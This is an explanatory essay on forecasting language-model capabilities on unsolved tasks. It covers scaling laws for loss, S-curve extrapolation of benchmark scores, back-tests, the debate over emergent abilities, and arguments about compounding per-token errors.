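# Predicting whether larger language models will solve tasks no model has yet solved

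## What it means to predict a task no model has yet solved

Capability forecasting for language models means trying to predict what a model will be able to do before anyone has built it. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers release these models in series, and each generation usually takes much more computation to train than the one before, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did compared with GPT-2. The hardest case to forecast is a task at which every existing model fails, because there are no successes to extrapolate from.

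Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, was a task no model had solved. Häggström recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that days before an AI proof appeared, the central estimate for its solution on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. The forecasters could see what earlier models had done, but they had no accepted method for using that record to predict a date.

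### The question stated exactly

Let T be a task, and suppose that several models, released one after another, have all failed at it. The forecaster wants this probability:

P(some model released by date t solves T with help h, given the record so far)

The number means little until T, t and h are fixed, and T has to include a standard of success. For example, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI system, "operating independently", will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematical questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis, or show it to be undecidable. The result must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Seventeen forecasters gave a median of December 2035, with about a quarter of the probability before 2030 and another quarter after August 2045. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not meet this standard,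 because it relied on what Häggström calls "judicious and patient prompting" by a mathematician, and an announcement does not satisfy the journal requirement. A forecaster could therefore have been badly wrong about the Riemann hypothesis without being wrong on the Metaculus question.

A model can fail every attempt at T and still have a pass rate (the probability that a single attempt succeeds) above zero. For example, a model with a pass rate of one in a thousand would fail all of a hundred attempts about 90% of the time.

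The probability also mixes two uncertainties that are better kept apart. Write C for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and consider the largest model available at date t:

P(success by t) = sum over C of P(the largest model has training compute C) × P(success with help h, given C)

This is a simplification, since training methods also change between generations. Still, it separates a question about money, chips and electricity from a question about how more computation affects performance on one particular task. People who agree on how fast developers will build larger models can still disagree by decades about T.

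### How developers train a language model

A model starts as a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, have random values. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training steps from there. The first is pretraining, in which the developer runs the network over a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next.

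A pretrained model is good at continuing text but rather bad at doing what a user asks. Developers therefore add post-training. They train the model on examples of instructions with suitable replies, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a checker, a procedure that tells correct answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite or a program that verifies proofs.

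Reinforcement learning with a checker matters for forecasting because it lets a developer train a model on problems whose solutions no human has written down, as long as the checker can recognise a correct solution. But if every attempt at an unsolved task T fails and the checker gives no credit for partial progress, all attempts score the same and training has nothing to reinforce. Progress on T must then come from practice on easier tasks that happens to carry over.

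Most people use a model through additional software, which Van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. This code builds prompts, processes answers, calls external tools and runs the model in a loop until the job is finished. A wrapper is more broadly anything added around a trained model to get more from it, including repeated attempts and teams of agents. It may be just a prompt that asks for chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Another wrapper is iterative critique, a loop in which the model or a second one criticises a draft and the draft goes back for revision. A wrapper may bring out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation, or supply something the model lacks, as a calculator does. In either case, researchers can say that all current models fail at T only for the wrappers that somebody has tried.

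### The scaling law for loss

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, varies with training compute in a regular way. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives the usual definition, which is the average negative log-likelihood per token on a test set. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, changes the sign, and averages the results over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

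A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute. The standard form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens the developer trains it on.
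- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, since nobody can foresee every word of a text.
- A/N^a is the additional loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the additional loss that comes from limited data and a limited number of training steps.
- A, B, a and b are positive constants that, like E, researchers obtain by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

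Training compute, C, depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Training on one token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so C is roughly 6 × N × D.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants on more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) later reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Because the exponents are so small, halving the size term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as many tokens. Halving the gap between a model's loss and E therefore takes roughly 49 times the training compute.

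The formula still lets a developer estimate the loss of a large model from smaller ones and decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

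### What the law leaves out

With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. These losses correspond to average (geometric mean) probabilities of 13.5% and 13.9% on the correct next token. On MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models) of exam questions in many subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. We cannot calculate that gap from the formula, let alone identify which questions account for it.

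Part of the trouble is that loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to the kind of argument T requires, and that a new model's loss on those tokens falls by one unit. This lowers its average loss by only one millionth of a unit, so a model could acquire the ability T requires without a visible change in the loss curve.

To predict task performance from loss, a forecaster needs a second curve that relates loss to the pass rate on T. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* fits an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores and speculates that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls, while others arrive in jumps. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that on knowledge-intensive tasks, lower loss did not bring equal gains in every domain. MMLU at least has scores to fit, but if every model has scored zero on a task, any curve that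 starts flat fits the data, wherever it later rises. Some scores do stay near zero over many model sizes before rising steeply, a pattern known as emergence. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3 that was enthusiastic about larger models, praised the clean loss curves and then asked, "How do we predict what emerges when?"

The law also covers only pretraining, with no term for reinforcement learning or wrappers. This omission has become more serious. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from post-training.

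Even when it is used only to predict loss, the scaling law is a summary of past measurements. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the formula to all of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, and it fit well. When they fitted it only to the models trained with less compute, leaving a fifty-fold gap in compute before the models they wanted to predict, the predictions got worse. Their own, more elaborate formula did better across gaps of up to a thousand-fold. Loss can therefore probably be predicted further ahead than the standard formula allows, but the researchers learned this by testing predictions against data they had held back.

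### What a tested theory would supply

To predict the path of the Moon's shadow during the 2045 eclipse, an astronomer starts with the measured positions and velocities of the Sun, Earth and Moon, then uses the laws of motion and gravitation to calculate where they will be. The prediction has an error of known size, and astronomers have tested the same equations on eclipses for three centuries. The calculation works the same way for a future eclipse as for a past one.

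Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, about 18 years, and could predict them without knowing why the cycle held. The scaling law for loss similarly allows prediction without an explanation of why it holds. Forecasters do not have even this kind of regularity for the pass rate on an unsolved task, and in this sense the subject has no established science. They have evidence, and some forecasts are better argued than others, but they lack a set of equations that takes a planned training run and a task as inputs, yields a probability of success, and has a record of being right.

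In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) surveyed claims about abilities that appear as models grow and concluded, "We do not yet have a theory with respect to capabilities themselves". They wrote that nobody knows in advance which tasks can be solved just by making models larger and which require a qualitative change in the network's internal structure. The mathematical results of 2026 came after their survey and showed what models could do, but did not supply the missing theory.

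Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They note that Kepler, Boyle and Ohm found regularities that physicists only later derived from deeper principles, and that neural networks are unusually easy to study because a researcher can record every parameter at every step of training. But they concede that no framework can yet reliably derive the exponents in the scaling law from the data and the network's design. The theory they expect would mainly describe aggregate quantities such as loss. They compare that theory to physics, and the study of a model's capabilities to psychology. Their programme could therefore succeed and still leave the question about T open for some time.

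### Three kinds of target

How much a forecaster can do without such a theory depends heavily on what T is.

Some tasks that no model has solved, such as certain benchmark questions, have answers that people already know. Before any model solves such a task, a forecaster can measure how long people take on it, which intermediate steps a model gets right, and how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The main danger is that the answer has leaked into the training text, in which case a later success would show little more than memorization.

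An open problem is a question whose answer nobody knows when the forecast is made. The forecaster can't use most of the earlier measurements, because there is no known answer to compare with and no human solving time, only a record of failed attempts. The problem may even be unsolvable as posed, which is why the Metaculus question had to allow for undecidability. But many open problems in mathematics have solutions that a checker can verify, so one success is enough, however many failures surround it. The AI's explanation of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, yet some experts were convinced within two days, after double-checking its certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs.

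Other tasks have no quick check. People may still disagree about whether a twenty-year economic plan is sound, or whether a new philosophical argument is any good, long after a model has produced it. So a developer has no dependable score to train on, and a forecaster may be unable to tell whether T has already been solved.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this difference to last. It argues that every task has a maximum reliability that no model of any size can exceed, and that this maximum is higher for verifiable tasks, such as formal proofs and code, than for ambiguous ones, such as creative writing. The limit also matters less when answers can be checked. If a model can never solve a certain kind of problem more than one time in ten, a mathematician with a proof checker can run it repeatedly and keep the attempt that passes,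 but someone who wants a sound economic plan has to judge which of the model's plans, if any, is sound.

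## Predicting task scores from training compute

Forecasters usually predict the benchmark score of a planned training run by fitting two curves, one from compute to loss and another from loss to score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this the traditional approach. The method requires a series of existing models with known compute and loss and at least a few correct answers on the task.

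### The two-step method

The first curve is the scaling law for loss in a shorter form. If a developer always divides the compute budget between model size and data in the best way, the law depends on training compute alone:

L(C) = E + K/C^g

K and g are positive constants, with g = ab/(a + b), where a and b are the exponents of the full law. With the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues, g is about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the gap between the loss and E.

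The second curve is S-shaped, because a score starts near the level of guessing and cannot rise above the maximum. A common version is:

S(L) = G + (H − G)/(1 + exp(k × (L − M)))

- S is the predicted score.
- G is the score from guessing, such as 25% on questions with four choices.
- H is the ceiling, which may lie below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes.
- M is the midpoint, the loss at which the score is halfway between G and H.
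- k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls.

This example uses invented numbers. E is 1.80, a model trained with 10^22 operations has a loss of 2.10, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gap between loss and E by a third. Nobody can guess the answers, so G is zero. The two existing models, trained with 10^21 and 10^22 operations, score 0.7% and 12%. The table compares three S-curves. k is 20.6 for the curve with the 60% ceiling and 20 for the other two.

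| Training compute | Loss | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 2.00 | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 2.032 | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 1.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.25 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 12% | 12% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 2.00 | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| 10^24 | 1.93 | 79% | 53% | 68% |

The curves with midpoints 2.00 and 2.032 both match the existing models' scores, but their forecasts for 10^24 operations differ by 26 points. Scores of 0.7% and 12% provide almost no information about where the curve will level off. Moving the midpoint from 2.00 to 1.97, a change of 1.5%, lowers the forecast for 10^23 operations by 15 points. The only evidence from the existing models that could have ruled out that shift is the difference between scores of 12% and 7%, which is five answers on a benchmark of 100 questions.

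Errors in the first step matter just as much. Near the midpoint of the first curve, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by five points.

Prediction methods differ in which loss they use, if any. *Item Response Scaling Laws* measures loss on the benchmark's own questions, which should be closer to the task than loss on general text. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without using loss.

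### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it published benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. Lukas Finnveden used those scores later that year in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* to estimate how much larger such models would have to be.

OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more text than the small ones needed to use compute efficiently. Plotting scores against model size would therefore have understated the gains from scaling up efficiently. Finnveden instead plotted scores against loss, and converted loss into compute using the scaling laws then available. This assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little.

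Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that guessing scored zero. The data were too noisy to show where an S-curve would bend, so the post gives both straight-line and S-shaped forecasts. Most categories improved at similar rates. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat over the smaller models and then rose quickly. On ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool earlier models, only the largest GPT-3 model had begun to improve.

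Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least about 1,000 times more compute, costing around $1 billion in 2020 prices, and would become more likely than not with 100,000 to 1 million times more. Finnveden called the important predictions "quite shaky", since models were likely to reach near-maximum scores on few of the benchmarks within the next hundredfold increase in compute.

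Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graphs in 2022, then PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. PaLM-2 led to much the same conclusions as PaLM, and GPT-4's average score was on the trend. GPT-4 did better than expected on grade-school science questions and worse on a pronoun resolution benchmark and a benchmark of reading comprehension with arithmetic.

This was encouraging, but the test was lenient. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. The developers had not published the models' training compute, so Finnveden relied on a leak for PaLM-2 and an outside estimate for GPT-4. Plausible values for PaLM-2 ranged from 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and the trend line matched its scores at a value within that range. Finnveden also replaced the older scaling laws with that of Hoffmann and colleagues in the 2023 graphs, and this change made the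 predicted progress faster even without the new scores.

### Back-tests at Epoch AI

A back-test checks a forecasting method against past results. The researcher fits curves to the weaker models only, uses them to predict the strongest models' scores, and compares the predictions with the actual scores. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen did this with 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The benchmarks were MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks.

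When Owen extrapolated an aggregate score across one order of magnitude of compute, the average error was 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, Owen's full paper gives an average error of 18 points. Over half of these tasks had errors below 10%, but a minority, many of them scored by multiple choice, had very large errors.

Aggregate scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, partly because errors cancel. If 25 tasks each had an independent error of 18 points, the error of their average would be about 18/√25, or 3.6 points. Real errors cancel less than this, since a wrong estimate of the loss shifts every task's predicted score in the same direction. Averaging also smooths the curve. If every task jumps from failure to success at a different loss, the average climbs gradually, which is much easier to extrapolate than a jump.

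Forecasts of total scores don't help predict whether a model will solve a single task T. A forecaster may correctly predict that the next model will answer 100 more questions out of a thousand without knowing whether T is one of them. Epoch AI also notes that the method works only once models have made some progress, because the scores of weak models give little warning of a steep rise.

### Pooling many model families

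A developer's series often contains only three to five models, which is very few for fitting an S-curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead pooled 77 publicly available models from 21 families. They could not simply plot all the models' scores against compute, because some families perform much better than others with the same compute.

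They took each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for the few weighted sums of scores that best capture how the models differ. One such sum, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised mathematics and code, and a third that mostly reflected programming, brought this to about 97%. The researchers treat the three numbers as a model's abilities and link them to compute and to task scores:

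Z = u × log(C) + v

S = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · Z + c)))

Z is the list of three abilities. The constants u and v are specific to each model family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. The weights w and the constant c are specific to the task and the same for every family, so they can be estimated using all 77 models.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that earlier work had called emergent. They fitted the formula to the weaker models' scores and used it to predict the stronger models' scores. On two-digit multiplication, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 11 points, compared with 33 points for a curve based on compute alone. On word unscrambling, it was 5 points, compared with 11. They also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's results on two benchmarks of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. The typical error on the held-out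 models was under 2 points on one benchmark and about 6 on the other.

These are good results, but they predict one score from other scores. To place GPT-4 on the ability dimensions, the researchers needed its results on simpler benchmarks, so GPT-4 already had to exist. For a model that nobody has trained, a forecaster must first extrapolate the abilities from compute, which adds another source of error. The dimensions also contain only what the eight benchmarks measure, so the formula can't represent anything T requires that none of them tests.

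### Bends beyond the fitted data

All these methods assume that the curve keeps its shape outside the range of the data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula that can bend. With a single bend it is:

y = a + b × x^(−p) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−q × f)

Here y is an error rate or some other measure of performance, and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or training data. The bend lies at x = d, and a small f makes it sharp. On logarithmic axes, y − a falls with slope p before the bend and p + q after it. In tests on 20 language datasets, the formula extrapolated best on 75% of them, while the best of the four older formulas did so on 10%.

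The same formula shows why some bends are impossible to foresee. With f = 0.1 and q = 5, the factor in the last bracket is 0.9995 at half the distance to the bend, so the bend has changed the curve by only 0.05%. At twice the distance to the bend, the factor is 0.03. Someone who measures performance only up to the halfway point will see an ordinary power law and cannot estimate d.

Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. The performance curve bent sharply at around 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate it only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated noise-free data from the fitted formula, the fit still needed points up to about 415, so measuring small runs more carefully would not have been enough.

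Most tasks may not behave like this. The data bend gently well before x reaches d, and some jumps look sharp only because researchers tested few models. When Ruan and colleagues plotted many models, they saw smooth S-curves on tasks where scores had seemed to jump.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to find out how common irregular curves are. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

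The 39% figure may understate how often the two-step method works, because the researchers counted only tasks whose scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed sudden S-shaped rises as irregular, although an S-curve might fit some of them. Their comparison of experimental setups is stronger evidence of the method's limits. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one study's scores rose and fell as scale increased, while another's followed a clean curve. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another case, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training datasets seemed better for a question-answering task. A curve that has worked for one laboratory's models may therefore fail for another's, even on the same benchmark.

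### Equal compute, different scores

The two-step method uses training compute as a summary of everything that matters about a model. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, tested this by training two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, changing only the proportions of the sources. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on several benchmarks. The researchers also found that publicly available models with the same loss on the test material could have different scores.

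To fix this, they proposed a weighted loss, in which tokens that matter for a task count for more. Their method again needs models with known scores, from which it learns the weights. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that equal ordinary loss does bring equal capability, provided the pretraining data stay the same. Developers keep changing their data, however, so this condition will often fail from one model generation to the next.

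Post-training also affects scores, so developers who start from the same pretrained model can get quite different results with identical pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore predict attainable scores instead of typical ones. Using about 7,000 models, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below at each compute budget. At 10^24 operations, this boundary was 54% on the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

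Zhang and colleagues then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Because only 2% of models should exceed the line, an error of two points can mean that twice as many do. Over all six benchmarks, the S-curve had an average calibration error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The researchers compared the periods only where their compute ranges overlapped, so they tested whether the boundary lasts over time, not whether it extends to larger compute budgets.

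In mathematics, the boundary kept rising. Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the mathematics benchmark, which suggests that better post-training caused much of the rise. This makes mathematical results harder to forecast from pretraining compute alone.

### How accurate recent forecasts are

Under controlled conditions, the two-step method can work well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted its curves to training runs of 10^18 to 10^20 operations, then trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest run. Both the loss and a combined benchmark score fell on the predicted curves. This was about as favourable a test as one could design, because the training method was the same throughout and the target was an aggregate.

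Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, added prompt length to the formula, since worked examples in the prompt can raise a score without further training. They fitted it to 12 versions of Meta's Llama-2 models on 65,500 test items. On these same models, the average error was 1.0 point for arithmetic, 3.7 for common-sense questions and 0.7 for translation. For a Llama-2 model left out of the fit, with about five times the compute of the largest fitted one, the errors were 0.2, 3.1 and 2.5 points. The formula was much less accurate outside the Llama-2 family. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the common-sense prediction was 26 points too low.

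Other researchers have looked for a better intermediate measure than loss for the two-step method. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) start with a solution written by an expert or a strong model. They run it through the model they are studying and record, for example, how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right steps when it is given them. Different measures and ways of weighting the tokens give 80 proxies, and the researchers choose the one that extrapolates best within the early part of training.

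They tested this on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They used the first 80,000 training steps to predict scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. The average error was 2.4 points with the proxies, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute, but the proxies had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. On a science test called OpenBookQA, the compute curve was almost exactly right, while the proxy was off by 6.9 points.

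*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* had concluded that the choice of proxy was unlikely to limit accuracy, but it compared more conventional measures, such as loss and the probability of the correct answer. The gain Patel and colleagues report may come from using whole solutions. It may also be specific to OLMo, since they followed one model as it trained for longer and did not predict the performance of a larger one.

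The first step, forecasting the loss, can also go wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. The experiments varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and an accurate one required 256. When the curves were extended much further, the forecasts depended mostly on E, the loss that remains however large the model is, and estimates of E varied widely from one sample of runs to another. A score predicted from such a loss will be very uncertain if it falls on the steep part of an S-curve.

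Patel and colleagues tested their extrapolations on multiple-choice benchmarks and say they have not yet shown the same for hard reasoning tasks. Small models may get nothing right on those tasks. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to get around this by giving the smaller models hints, measuring how accuracy changes with the amount of help, and extrapolating to larger models with no hints.

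## Reading progress when every model scores zero

Suppose three successive model generations each attempt a task 100 times and fail every time. Their pass rates could be rising from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand, in which case the next generation may well succeed. They could also all be exactly zero. The chance of seeing 300 failures is about 99% in the first case and 100% in the second, so a forecaster can hardly tell the two apart from the failures alone.

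### A task with fifty steps

Progress can stay hidden like this even when models improve steadily at every part of a task. Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that a model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the result. Then:

pass rate = p^50

| Probability of getting one step right | Pass rate | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
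| 0.70 | 0.000002% | 56 million |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 190 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 |

Going from 0.70 to 0.80 multiplies the pass rate by almost 800, but the models at both levels will almost certainly score zero in 100 attempts. Even the model at 0.90 will score zero about 60% of the time.

The formula also shows how long a task a model can manage. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles that number. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that progress can seem to slow on benchmarks of short tasks while the length of task a model can finish is growing quickly.

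Forecasting would still be hard if we knew p. If a forecaster predicts that the next model will reach 0.97 and it reaches 0.96 or 0.98, the pass rate will be 13% or 36% instead of 22%. The number of steps matters just as much, and nobody knows how many steps the solution to an open problem has. A model at 0.99 would complete 500 steps only 0.7% of the time.

### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases of emergence and argued that nobody could predict these steep rises in performance just by extrapolating from smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

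Word in Context is a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3 failed because of its left-to-right design or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the left-to-right design, with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and it scored above chance. The earlier failures therefore did not prove that left-to-right models could not do the task.

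Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. They assumed that the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, so that the probability p of a correct token rises smoothly too. If an answer has five tokens and must match exactly, the score is about p^5. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

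Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the steep rise became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict score but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, though this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those metrics. They acknowledge that token errors are not really independent, but their formula still reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

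Wei answered in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a near miss like 37 is of no use. Wei agreed that a smoother measure would be valuable if it predicted when the strict score would rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that one did. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues had found that loss on the correct answers improved while scores were still near chance, but this improvement did not predict when the scores would rise sharply. For one of the tasks, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve itself had a large kink.

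Some later evidence also suggests that the choice of metric cannot explain everything. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still saw jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used a continuous score based on probabilities. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual kind of network in a language model, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however it is scored.

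The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a prediction, and less about the data. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps look smooth in retrospect, while Wei wanted a forecast made from the smaller models alone. Ruan and colleagues later made some such forecasts, as the previous section described, but for tasks on which some weaker models already had a little success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accepts that a scoring threshold can create an apparent jump, but also that real changes of mechanism are possible. To check for a threshold effect, it recommends using continuous scores, separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the prompts.

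### An early argument about larger models

The same issue had come up on the forum LessWrong, where the blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), posted *larger language models may disappoint you*. The blogger accepted that loss would keep falling and that a model which predicted text perfectly would have a large share of all human abilities, but doubted that feasible increases in compute would make models smarter fast enough to matter. On this view, scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already show, making them more reliable without adding new ones.

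A commenter who was more enthusiastic about scaling replied that greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a task takes 100 tokens and a single bad token makes the attempt fail, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time will succeed about three times in 100,000. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The commenter added that some wrappers may be similarly all-or-nothing, because they can correct occasional errors but not frequent ones.

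In reply, nost asked why the quality of ordinary generated text improves smoothly, given that writing is also a long series of steps. One reason is that an odd word rarely ruins a text, and another is that even small models choose acceptable words nearly all the time. The commenter's argument therefore applies when larger models raise the success rate per step through a critical range, such as from 90% to 99.9% for a task of 100 steps. nost conceded that, by continuity, this has to happen somewhere for any multi-step task.

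The concession considerably weakens the original argument, because a forecaster who sees only zeros cannot tell how close the models are to that range. nost also predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict this, but they do not show what larger pretrained models could have done alone, because post-training and wrappers contributed to them.

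The post also argued that prompting can badly underestimate what a model can do, and this point has held up better. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of the task. nost thought that OpenAI's prompts for Word in Context were especially poor. The commenter reported that GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when given a plain description of the task, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation. A score of zero may therefore mean that the test failed to draw out an ability the model has.

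### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same mathematics to argue that language models are "doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. The lecture slides of LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, give this probability that an answer of n tokens is correct:

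P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun concluded that this compounding of errors is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if each token has a 1% chance of error, and about every 700 if that chance is 0.1%.

Miranda, who had also worked on the 2023 critique of emergence, points out that the formula depends on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

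The share of entirely correct answers depends on whether errors are independent. If answers of 100 tokens average one error each and the errors are independent, about 37% of answers contain none. If the errors cluster, so that one answer in ten contains ten errors and the rest contain none, 90% are entirely correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the exponential formula is accurate only under independence, and that language models depart from it because each token they generate depends on their earlier output.

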